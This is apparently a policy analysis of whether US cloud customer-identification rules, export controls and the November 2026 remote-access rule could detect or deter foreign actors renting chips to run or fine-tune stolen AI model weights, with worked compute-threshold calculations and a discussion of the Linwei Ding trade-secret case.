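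It is hard to find technical signals that are independent of each other. Power use and network traffic both depend on the workload, so a lawful company whose power use resembles a thief's will probably have similar traffic. If half of the 500 wrongly flagged customers also set off the second signal, 250 would remain, and only about one flagged customer in 300 would be the thief. Information about the customer, such as an order far too large for the company's known income, is more likely to be independent of the technical signals.

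Information from the developer could help even more by reducing the number of customers to test. Suppose a developer discovers a theft and tells the provider the date and the approximate size of the files. If only 50 customers, including the thief, have brought in that much data since that date, the original test would wrongly flag an average of 0.5 of the other 49, and a flagged customer would be the thief about 65 percent of the time.

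## What happens after a customer is flagged

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that cannot verify a foreign customer's identity restricts or closes the account under its own procedures and mentions the account in an annual form sent to Commerce. If the provider knows that a foreign customer is training a large model, it must send Commerce a report. The proposal requires nothing of a provider that only suspects a customer is running stolen weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked commenters whether providers should have to report "red flags", meaning signs of possible malicious cyber activity, but did not include that duty in the proposal.

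### The timetable for reports

Under Section 7.308, a provider must report a covered transaction within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller has the same 15 days to report to the American provider, which must file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If Commerce asks follow-up questions, the provider has 15 days to answer.

The table gives the latest permitted dates, assuming the seller learns of the training on the day the customer signs up and Commerce sends its questions as soon as the report arrives.

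| Step | Customer of an American provider | Customer of a foreign reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Seller learns of the training | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Reseller reports to the provider | Not needed | Day 15 |
| Provider reports to Commerce | Day 15 | Day 30 |
| Provider answers Commerce's questions | Day 30 | Day 45 |

The reseller's and provider's deadlines can conflict. A reseller's 15 days can start when it learns of the training, but the provider's 30 days start with the transaction. If a reseller discovered on day 40 that a customer had been training a large model since signing up, the provider would already have missed its deadline.

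The provider may keep serving the customer while it prepares its report to Commerce and while Commerce reads it. Section 7.308 sets no deadline for Commerce to respond and gives it no power to order a halt. This makes some sense for the customers the Bureau had in mind, most of whom would be lawful companies in the middle of expensive training runs.

A provider that fails to report risks a civil penalty of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The nine-hour fine-tuning run in the earlier example would earn the provider about $1,500, so a provider that was unsure whether the rule covered such a job would be wise to report it. Commerce would then have to pick out the worrying cases from many harmless ones. The customer could also break the rule by lying. Section 7.309 forbids false statements to Commerce, including those made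 "indirectly through any other person", which would probably cover a false name that a provider passed on in its report.

The American provider has 30 days to drop a reseller that it knows is still failing to check its customers. The draft sets a more lenient process for a reseller that fails to report training runs. The provider first asks for evidence that the reseller complies, and suspends service only if it learns that the reseller still does not. There is no fixed deadline, and service can resume once the reseller gives adequate assurances. Cutting off a reseller also cuts off its lawful customers, while a thief could upload the weights to another company's machines in less than a day.

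### Barring a person or a country

Commerce's main power to block customers is in section 7.307, which sets out how the Secretary of Commerce would use the "special measures" of Order 13984 against a foreign person or country. The Secretary could open a case with or without a referral from another agency or a provider. The Secretary would have to consult the heads of at least six other departments and agencies, weigh the harm to American providers and lawful business, and issue an unclassified written determination. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by U.S. Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* (2024), the proposal did not suggest any particular country for these measures.

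According to the preamble, a determination would take effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register, but under the draft text the measure would apply as soon as the Secretary issues the determination. Neither limits how long the investigation may take. A measure lapses after 365 days unless the Secretary extends it. Executive Order 13984 forbids any special measure in the first 180 days after Commerce issues its final regulations on customer identification.

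The Secretary probably could not use a special measure against someone who only runs stolen weights. To bar a person, the Secretary needs reasonable grounds to find a "pattern of conduct" of renting American servers for malicious cyber activity, or of offering them for that purpose. The draft defines such activity as seeking to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. Breaking into a developer's network to copy weights clearly fits. Running the copy later on a rented server fits less well, because the intruder has already breached the developer's confidentiality and nobody is using the server to attack anything. Commerce could argue that each new use prolongs the breach. Its case would be much easier to make if the thief used the model to find ways into other people's networks, but a single rental might still not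 amount to a pattern.

A report on AI training would not solve this problem. Section 7.308 covers models that could help attackers, but a special measure under section 7.307 requires evidence of malicious activity. Commerce could fully believe a report about an alarming training run and still lack grounds for a special measure. Section 7.305 mentions one other route, a review under Commerce's older programme on technology supplied by foreign adversaries, but that programme is poorly suited to cases where the foreigner is the buyer.

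### A one-day job and a six-month service

Suppose a thief opens an account, fine-tunes the stolen model for nine hours on 64 chips, downloads the result and abandons the account. Suppose also, in the scheme's favour, that Commerce counts fine-tuning as reportable and that the provider knows about it from the start. The provider's report is still not due until two weeks after the job has ended, and its answers to Commerce's questions could arrive two weeks after that. A special measure could then stop the named customer from renting again, but the thief may not have planned to reuse that name.

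A service that runs for six months leaves much more time to act. Serving a model is not reportable, so the provider would need some other reason for suspicion, such as orders far beyond the customer's apparent means. If the provider refers the customer to Commerce on day 30 and the investigation takes 90 days, Commerce publishes its determination on day 120, and it takes effect on day 150. The thief loses the last month of the service, after paying about $630,000 to rent 64 H100s.

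Ninety days would be fast, since Commerce took at least 22 months from opening its investigation of Megaspeed to putting the company on the Entity List. During an investigation of that length, a thief could finish the project or form a new company and take the weights to another provider. If the thief used a new company, officials would have to show that the barred person was behind the new account.

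The provider could act much sooner on its own. Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend a customer who breaks the law. For providers that want an exemption from the identity checks, the draft lists possible responses to a red flag, including contacting the customer, closing the account, notifying law enforcement, and deciding that no response is warranted. But a provider that suspends a lawful customer loses business and may face a claim for breach of contract. In the earlier example, only about one flagged customer in 560 was the thief, so if the provider suspended everyone it flagged, almost all of the suspensions would be mistakes.

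### What two years of records could show

The proposal would help more after a theft is discovered. Order 13984 states that foreign attackers "destroy evidence" before officials can obtain information through the courts. A thief who wiped a rented disk could not erase the customer file from the provider's identity checks. The provider would keep that file for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. It would contain names, payment details, login records, and a copy or description of any identity documents the provider relied on.

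Suppose a developer finds in its logs that someone copied its weights on 3 March from a particular IP address. Investigators ask cloud providers which accounts connected from that address in the following weeks. One provider finds an account that a small trading company opened on 5 March. The card that paid for it also paid for an account at a second provider, where the listed owner is a director of a third company. The IP address alone would prove little, since many customers of a commercial privacy service can share one. Combined with the payment card and the director's name, it could lead investigators to a suspect who had used a different company each time.

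American investigators can generally obtain a subscriber's name, payment details and connection records with a subpoena, but they need a warrant for stored files. A developer would usually have to go through the police or a court to get the records, because the draft restricts outsiders' access to them. Providers may share threat information with each other, but the draft does not require them to. Sharing it would help to trace a thief who moves between providers.

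These files would show who rented the machines but not what ran on them. The provider's billing data could also show that the customer used 64 chips for nine hours. To prove that the chips were running stolen weights, investigators would need a surviving disk, the thief's computer or a witness.

Order 13984 listed national identification numbers among the records to keep, but the Bureau left them out, so investigators would have to match accounts by names, cards and addresses. If a customer came through a foreign reseller, the reseller would hold the customer's file, and investigators might need a foreign government's help to get it.

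Two years is also short. American banks must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for the crimes most likely to apply to stolen weights. Providers could therefore delete a customer's file while prosecution was still possible.

### Which crime a prosecutor would charge

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by deliberately accessing a computer without authorisation. It is well suited to prosecuting an intruder who broke into a developer's network, but not a company that bought the weights from the intruder and ran them on lawfully rented machines. It is also poorly suited to prosecuting an employee who stole files they had permission to open, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that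 people do not violate the law's ban on exceeding authorised access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain.

Trade-secret law covers more of these cases. The Economic Espionage Act punishes people who steal or copy a trade secret, or who receive, buy or possess one knowing that it was stolen. Unpublished weights fit its definition well if the developer took reasonable steps to protect them, since their value comes largely from competitors not having them. After a public leak, a person who downloaded the weights could argue that they were no longer secret. A company that bought weights privately could claim that it thought the seller had a right to them, and the prosecutor would have to prove otherwise. The law also applies to foreigners abroad if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States, and running the weights on an American server might count.

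The Act separately criminalizes economic espionage, which requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how hard that can be to prove. From May 2022 to April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights. Business Today (2026) reported that, while still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large AI models.

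In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Each espionage count had carried up to 15 years in prison, and each trade-secret count carried up to 10.

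Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and was ordered to pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Other thieves have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, received 46 months, according to the Justice Department. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from his employer, some of them about detecting missile launches.

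Ding's lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). Someone caught serving a stolen model to customers could hardly use that defense. But evidence of commercial use would not establish a link to a foreign government, so a company that ran stolen weights for profit would most likely face only the trade-secret charge.

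The dates in the case also show how little time a two-year limit can leave investigators. The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, 22 months after his first uploads. If he had also rented a server in May 2022 and abandoned it that month, the provider could have deleted the customer file in May 2024, two months after his arrest. By February 2025, when prosecutors expanded the charges, the file might have been gone unless investigators had already obtained it or asked the provider to preserve it.

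The government can also penalise companies abroad that it cannot easily prosecute. In October 2026, 31 months after Ding's arrest, it sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They were Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. According to China Money Network, the sanctions ban Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds. That ban alone would not stop a cloud provider from renting them a server, but a provider that checked government lists would have a reason to question them.

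### When nobody knows about the theft

Google cooperated with the investigation of Ding, and officials knew whose accounts to examine. But if a developer has not noticed that its weights were stolen, no one asks providers for records, and the providers have no reason to search them. The limit on retention then favours thieves who finish quickly, because the two years begin when the customer last logs in, and do not begin while a service is still running. If a fine-tuning customer last logs in on 1 March 2027, the provider may delete the file on 1 March 2029, and a developer that discovers the theft in summer 2029 may be too late to obtain it.

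Commerce might keep a report on AI training longer than the provider keeps its own file, since the draft does not tell Commerce to delete old reports. Officials who learned of a theft years later could search these reports for foreign customers who had fine-tuned a large model soon after the theft. This would work only if Commerce had counted fine-tuning as reportable and the provider had known what the customer was doing. A customer who only served the model would not appear in the reports.

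The proposal would therefore do little to detect the use of stolen weights, because only large-scale training triggers a flag, and the thief can skip that step. It would be much more useful to investigators who already had a date, an IP address or a name from the developer, an informant or an intelligence agency, provided they asked before the records expired.

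## What the rules in force since 2025 cover

The 2024 proposal would apply to US persons who rent out computing, including an American company's branches abroad, and to foreign companies only if they resell American capacity. A thief could therefore avoid it by renting from, for example, a Malaysian cloud company that owns its chips.

Export controls reach further than the 2024 proposal because they apply to a chip no matter who owns it. Nvidia has its H100s made in Taiwan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rules. BIS can therefore attach conditions to a Malaysian company's H100s, which the proposal could not do.

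Since January 2025, Commerce has used export controls several times to influence who may use chips remotely. Many of these measures concern what can be called D:5 companies, which are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries form group D:5 in the export regulations and include China, Russia and Iran.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it depends on |
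|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights (January 2025) | Never enforced, now removed | The model's original training and where the weights go |
| Policy statement on AI training (May 2025) | Guidance | Training for a D:5 company, with knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
| Rule on H200-class chips for China (January 2026) | In force | Who uses the chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Foreign remote access, as later rules would define it |
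| November 2026 rule | In force | Quantity of computing and the customer's headquarters |

### A control on the weights themselves

The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), put model weights on the list of controlled exports for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It left out closed models less capable than the best published ones. Exporting listed weights would generally have required a licence, with an exception for companies from close allies. A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

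A thief who copied the weights to a foreign server without a licence would have committed an additional crime. Wilful violations of the export regulations carry up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for the trade-secret counts against Linwei Ding. Prosecutors would not have had to show that the weights were a trade secret or that a foreign government benefited.

The listing could also have affected cloud providers. The export regulations forbid anyone to store, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. If a developer had discovered a theft and sent cloud companies the hashes of its files, a provider that found a match and kept hosting the files would have risked breaking the law, even if the customer was only serving the model. No other American rule has come as close to a ban on hosting stolen weights.

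But the control had large gaps. It might not have covered the 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, since the developer could have trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A thief who copied weights from one American server to another and ran them there would not have exported anything. And a provider that did not know about the theft would have had no reason to look for the files.

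The Diffusion Rule regulated cloud computing mainly through conditions on chip sales. For certain sales, according to JD Supra, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips outside a list of allied countries, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service" access. The promise therefore covered renting out the chips as well as shipping them. If the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeded 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the promise to BIS before the first shipment. BIS also planned to approve certain data-centre operators in advance and to require 60 days' notice before they moved chips between countries.

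These conditions applied whether or not the customer was training a model, so a customer in a country outside the list would have had trouble renting such chips for any purpose, including serving a stolen model. But BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were to begin, that it would not enforce the rule. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS deleted it in November 2026. Sending unpublished weights abroad can still require a licence, for example when they go to certain embargoed countries or military users.

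### Training for companies in embargoed countries

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned that existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply to training a model for a D:5 company. A seller might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if the seller knew that the provider would use them for such training and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. On the same terms, a foreign data centre might need a licence to start using chips it already had for such training.

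The statement also covered "support" by US persons, which can include providing a service under a contract. It could apply to an American cloud provider even if no chip crossed a border. But the provider would have to know that its machines were training a model for a D:5 company and that the model had a weapons or military-intelligence use. Serving a stolen model would not count as training, and a thief who fine-tuned one could hide the purpose from the provider.

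A thief might buy chips instead of renting them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to D:5 companies even outside the embargoed countries. The requirement dates from November 2023, but the end of the Diffusion Rule had left some exporters unsure whether it still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could not lawfully receive H100s without a licence.

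At that point the same subsidiary could still rent H100s in another operator's data centre in Singapore. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice. It made buying chips harder for a D:5 company with stolen weights but did not stop the company from renting them.

### Customer screening for H200s in China

The rule that most resembles the customer checks of the 2024 proposal applies to chips that BIS allows into China. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

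One of BIS's conditions is that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Its examples of such parties are ones that other parts of the export regulations already restrict. Applicants must also list remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent laboratory must check what they are capable of, but it does not check how anyone later uses them.

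These conditions apply to inference as well as training and have no minimum number of chips, so a small customer running stolen weights could appear on the list of remote users. But the list would give officials little reason to stop a company with an ordinary name and no restrictions against it. A customer who signed up after BIS granted the licence might not be on the list.

According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a commercial summary of the rule, exporters must also verify limits on transferring model weights. These limits might make it harder to move a stolen model on or off the machines, but only if the machines use chips supplied under these licences. A Chinese customer could still use a domestic cloud running on Chinese chips or smuggled American ones.

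### The November 2026 rule

Foreign data centres could rent out American-designed chips fairly freely because BIS had long held that access to computing is not an export. As Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations do not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud. It reaffirmed that view in 2014. Someone in Beijing could therefore be allowed to run calculations on an H100 in Malaysia without a licence, even though shipping the chip to Beijing required one.

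In November 2026 BIS narrowed this freedom. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will give D:5 companies a "significant volume" of computing power, but does not declare that cloud access is an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 12 million TPP. BIS will consider applications case by case.

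Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (2026). It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

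**When a licence is needed.** The requirement first applies when somebody exports the chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. That person needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to such a data centre. As in the 2024 proposal, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. The knowledge that matters is about who will use the chips and how much computing they will get, not whether those users have a right to their model.

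A data centre's owner or operator will also need a licence if the centre received its chips for European customers and later gives D:5 companies more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner or operator who had no part in the original sale. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them. An operator has to know enough about its small customers to tell whether they count towards the threshold. The rule could therefore lead a foreign data centre to ask a customer renting 64 chips about its parent company, even though that rental alone would not require a licence.

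The ownership questions resemble those in the 2024 proposal, but the location of a parent company's headquarters matters more here than whether any individual holds 25 percent. This works better for state-owned companies, because BIS doesn't need to find an individual owner. The rule is still vulnerable to the kind of uncertainty that surrounded Megaspeed, a company officials suspect of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). It also seems to fit companies better than individuals, who don't have headquarters. A company from a D:5 country can still use a front company to hide where it is based, and a criminal group based outside D:5 may not need to hide its location.

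**Training and inference.** The summary of the rule says that the restrictions will make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models, while the background section refers to computing power for "training or running" them. The threshold covers both uses, since TPP measures the chips' capacity regardless of how the customer uses them. The rule would therefore cover a D:5 company serving a stolen model on enough foreign chips, although the 2024 proposal would not have required a report on it.

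BIS does not mention the use of stolen weights as a concern. It does list "algorithmic theft", but as an activity that advanced models could support, alongside espionage, cyberattacks and weapons development.

**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or choose posts on social media. The type of workload therefore matters. A customer running a stolen language model could claim to be using its thousand chips for a clothing retailer's recommender system. The operator could judge the claim partly by the customer's business, but could not inspect the software on an encrypted machine.

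A data centre that provided this much computing to D:5 companies before publication has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". Until then, an existing customer with stolen weights can probably keep using a large cluster while it finishes its work or moves to smaller clusters.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are made. The licence requirement may reduce the supply of chips to local cloud companies, but it does not require anyone to identify what customers run.

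### What 12 million TPP means in chips

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

At 15,832 TPP per H100, a data centre could give D:5 companies at most 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold of 12 million TPP. The 64-chip rental in the earlier example comes to 1,013,248 TPP, or about 8 percent of the threshold. The table shows the same conversion for other uses of stolen weights, on the assumption that each thief is a D:5 company renting from a single foreign data centre.

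| Use of the stolen model | H100s | TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-hour fine-tuning run, or 20 expert users | 64 | 1.0 million | 8% |
| 20 expert users, model ten times larger | 640 | 10.1 million | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1.28 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 132% |
| Service with DeepSeek's early-2025 traffic | 4,900 | 77.6 million | 646% |
| 100,000 agents | 6,000 | 95.0 million | 792% |

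The November threshold is much lower than the interim test in Order 14110. At 30 percent utilization, 757 H100s would take about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The reinforcement learning run in the table uses 1 percent as many operations, yet its thousand chips exceed the November threshold from the start. The order's separate condition on cluster speed, measured in H100s, was about 132 times the November threshold.

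The rule counts capacity rather than total use, so running the same machines for longer does not bring a customer closer to the threshold. A D:5 company could serve a stolen model on 64 chips for ten years and still be at 8 percent of the threshold. It takes fewer newer chips to cross it. A B300 has a TPP of roughly 55,000 at Nvidia's published speeds, so the threshold is about 220 of them. The eight B300s that can hold Kimi K3 would be less than 4 percent of that.

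The threshold may also apply to all of a data centre's D:5 customers combined rather than to each one. Wiley Rein describes it as computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If BIS adds the customers together, twelve companies with 64 H100s each would have 768 and exceed the limit, and the operator would need a licence even if only one of them was using stolen weights. If BIS counts each company separately, none of them would come close to the limit.

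BIS also adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This prevents an operator from staying below the threshold by splitting a large cluster among connected buildings. It would be less effective against a thief who rents from unrelated companies. The service with DeepSeek's traffic needs 4,900 H100s. Because the copies of the model run independently, the thief could rent 700 at each of seven separate data centres and stay below the threshold at each one.

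BIS could argue that the thief's software links those seven data centres by directing users to whichever one is free. But each operator would know only about its own 700 chips. The thief would also have to persuade seven companies, rather than one, that it was an acceptable customer.

Training a leading model from scratch is much harder to split up in this way. The rule therefore hinders training more than inference, even though the same threshold applies to both.

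### Data centres inside the United States

The rule refers to data centres "wherever located", but its licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a country. Selling a chip from one American company to another for use in the United States is not an export or reexport. Nor is it a transfer under the export regulations, which use "transfer (in-country)" for a change of user or use within a foreign country. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to "overseas" data centres.

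Data centres inside the United States therefore appear to fall outside the rule. A supplier that needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could apparently rent the company the same number in Virginia without one. Other laws could still prevent the rental, such as sanctions on the customer or the controls on support for military intelligence.

The 2024 proposal was strongest here because it would have required American providers to identify foreign customers even if they rented a single chip. The November rule deals with large rentals abroad to companies from particular countries. If Commerce had finalized the proposal, each would have filled much of the other's geographical gaps, but neither would have covered a small rental from a foreign cloud.

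### Reactions from supporters and industry

Supporters mainly welcomed the end of an inconsistency between buying chips and renting them. They saw little sense in stopping a company from importing a thousand chips and then letting it use the same thousand in another country. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". He argued in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited gaps in export controls for years.

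The rule's political purpose was to control Chinese access to chips, and it achieves that purpose even when the customer has trained its own model lawfully.

Industry's objections mostly concern how to calculate the threshold and how BIS treats past business. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP figure and the method for adding up linked data centres. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing for D:5 customers from the rest. The firm calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". Operators had reason to rely on the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, so they may object if BIS now treats those arrangements as violations.

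The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may return if BIS grants licences. The firm also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. A customer inside China might therefore find restricted chips without renting abroad.

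SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may respond by training models in China and running them overseas. This would make sense if they can divide inference among data centres that each stay below the threshold. The shift would also make a thief harder to notice, because more lawful Chinese customers would be renting moderate numbers of foreign chips for the same kind of work.

### The Remote Access Security Act

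Congress has considered giving Commerce more direct power over cloud access. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote access by foreign persons under the Export Control Reform Act, as it already can exports, reexports and transfers. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. No Senate vote had been reported by early December, and the bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

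The November rule achieves part of the bill's purpose by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. The bill could still matter because it would let Commerce regulate the rental itself. Commerce might then be able to set rules for American data centres, where the chips have never left the country, and for smaller rentals than the November rule covers.

Other bills focus on hardware. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require ways to verify the location of exported chips, which could help expose smuggling. It would do little against someone running stolen weights on rented chips, because those chips would be where their owner said they were. In June 2026, Moolenaar also backed a bipartisan bill to protect export controls on AI chips (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, 2026).

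The Remote Access Security Act would not by itself require cloud providers to check their customers. Commerce would first have to write rules specifying which customers need a licence, how much computing they may use without one, and whether the purpose matters. If Commerce copied the 12 million TPP threshold, a thief with 64 H100s would remain well below it in the United States too.

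## How screening could be extended to inference

A company that serves a stolen model on 64 H100s stays far below the November 2026 threshold, and the 2024 proposal would not have required a report on it. *Beyond Training* compares existing rules based on training-compute thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty on inference.

During the consultation on the 2024 proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked why Commerce wanted to monitor the training of large models rather than their deployment, since much of the harm depends on how people use a model. Criminals had already used Llama 2, whose weights Meta published, for malicious cyber activity. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that Commerce might target such activity more precisely by identifying where customers deploy dual-use models, if this was technically feasible.

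### How much work a lower threshold would create

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It assumed that each identity check would take a manager 20 minutes and cost about $39. At the high end, all 1,837 firms would each check 1,000 new accounts a year, at a total cost of $71.5 million. At the low end, 20 firms would each check 100 accounts, at a total cost of about $78,000.

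A report on AI training would also take the provider 20 minutes. The Bureau expected 500 such notifications a year and assumed that two officials would spend ten hours each on every one. It put the government's cost at $409,200, but its own figures give

500 × 2 × 10 hours × $102.30 = $1,023,000.

The lower total would be correct if each official needed only four hours.

There appears to be no public count of customers who rent 64 or more accelerators, so this estimate of a lower threshold's effect is only illustrative. It assumes that 500 foreign customers each rent at least 757 H100s, roughly the November threshold, and that the number of customers doubles each time the minimum size halves, which is roughly how company sizes are distributed. A 64-chip threshold would then cover 500 × 757 ÷ 64, or about 5,900 foreign customers. The table also assumes equal numbers of American and foreign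 customers, and that the provider files one report a year on each.

| Who is reported | Reports a year | Providers' hours | Officials' hours | Full-time officials | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bureau's estimate for training | 500 | 170 | 10,000 | 5 | $1.0 million |
| Foreign customers with 64 H100s | 5,900 | 1,970 | 118,000 | 57 | $12.1 million |
| All customers with 64 H100s | 11,800 | 3,930 | 236,000 | 113 | $24.1 million |
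| All customers with 32 H100s | 23,600 | 7,870 | 472,000 | 227 | $48.3 million |

On these assumptions, reading a report takes sixty times as long as filing it. A rule-maker could therefore save the most time by having providers keep the information on file and report only selected customers.

### Checking every large customer

Providers could verify everyone who rents more than 64 accelerators, including Americans, whatever the purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes KYC checks for large-scale computing that cover the customer's owners, key personnel and stated purpose. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a comment from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also recommends KYC and points out that providers can cut off access at any stage. The 64-chip threshold and the explicit inclusion of Americans are hypothetical additions.

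If screening included Americans, a thief with an American front company would face the same questions as a foreign customer. The provider would also no longer have to determine who is American before deciding whom to check. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), a trade association, suggested treating customers as American if they signed up from an American IP address, gave an American billing address, or certified that they were American. A thief could meet the first condition by connecting through a cheap rented server in Virginia.

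The coalition argued that the Bureau had badly underestimated the cost of identity checks. It cited a 2022 survey in which global banks reported that each KYC review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of its members said a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme.

These costs are a strong argument against checking everyone who opens a small account, but a weaker one against checking large customers. Renting 64 H100s costs about $4,200 a day, so even the most expensive bank review would cost about one day's rent. Reviewing all 11,800 customers in the example at $4,500 each would cost $53 million, less than the Bureau's high estimate for twenty-minute checks on everyone. The delay is a bigger problem, since few customers would wait a month to start a nine-hour job. A provider could start with a quick check and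 finish the full review while the customer works, but a thief with a short job would finish it before the review ended.

Any threshold based on the number of chips would need frequent revision. Eight B300s can hold Kimi K3, but they have less than half the total processing performance of 64 H100s. A threshold based on memory would suit inference better, because the memory a model needs determines the smallest rental that can run it. The earlier example's 2-terabyte model would fit on seven B300s, or on four if the thief compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. A limit low enough to catch the compressed copy would therefore cover anyone who rents a single eight-B300 server.

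*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a customer rejected by one provider can divide the work among several others. A thief could run copies of a stolen model at different providers, but could hardly split a single copy between them. A screening threshold set near the memory needed for one copy would therefore still apply at each provider. Screening would not stop a thief with a convincing front company.

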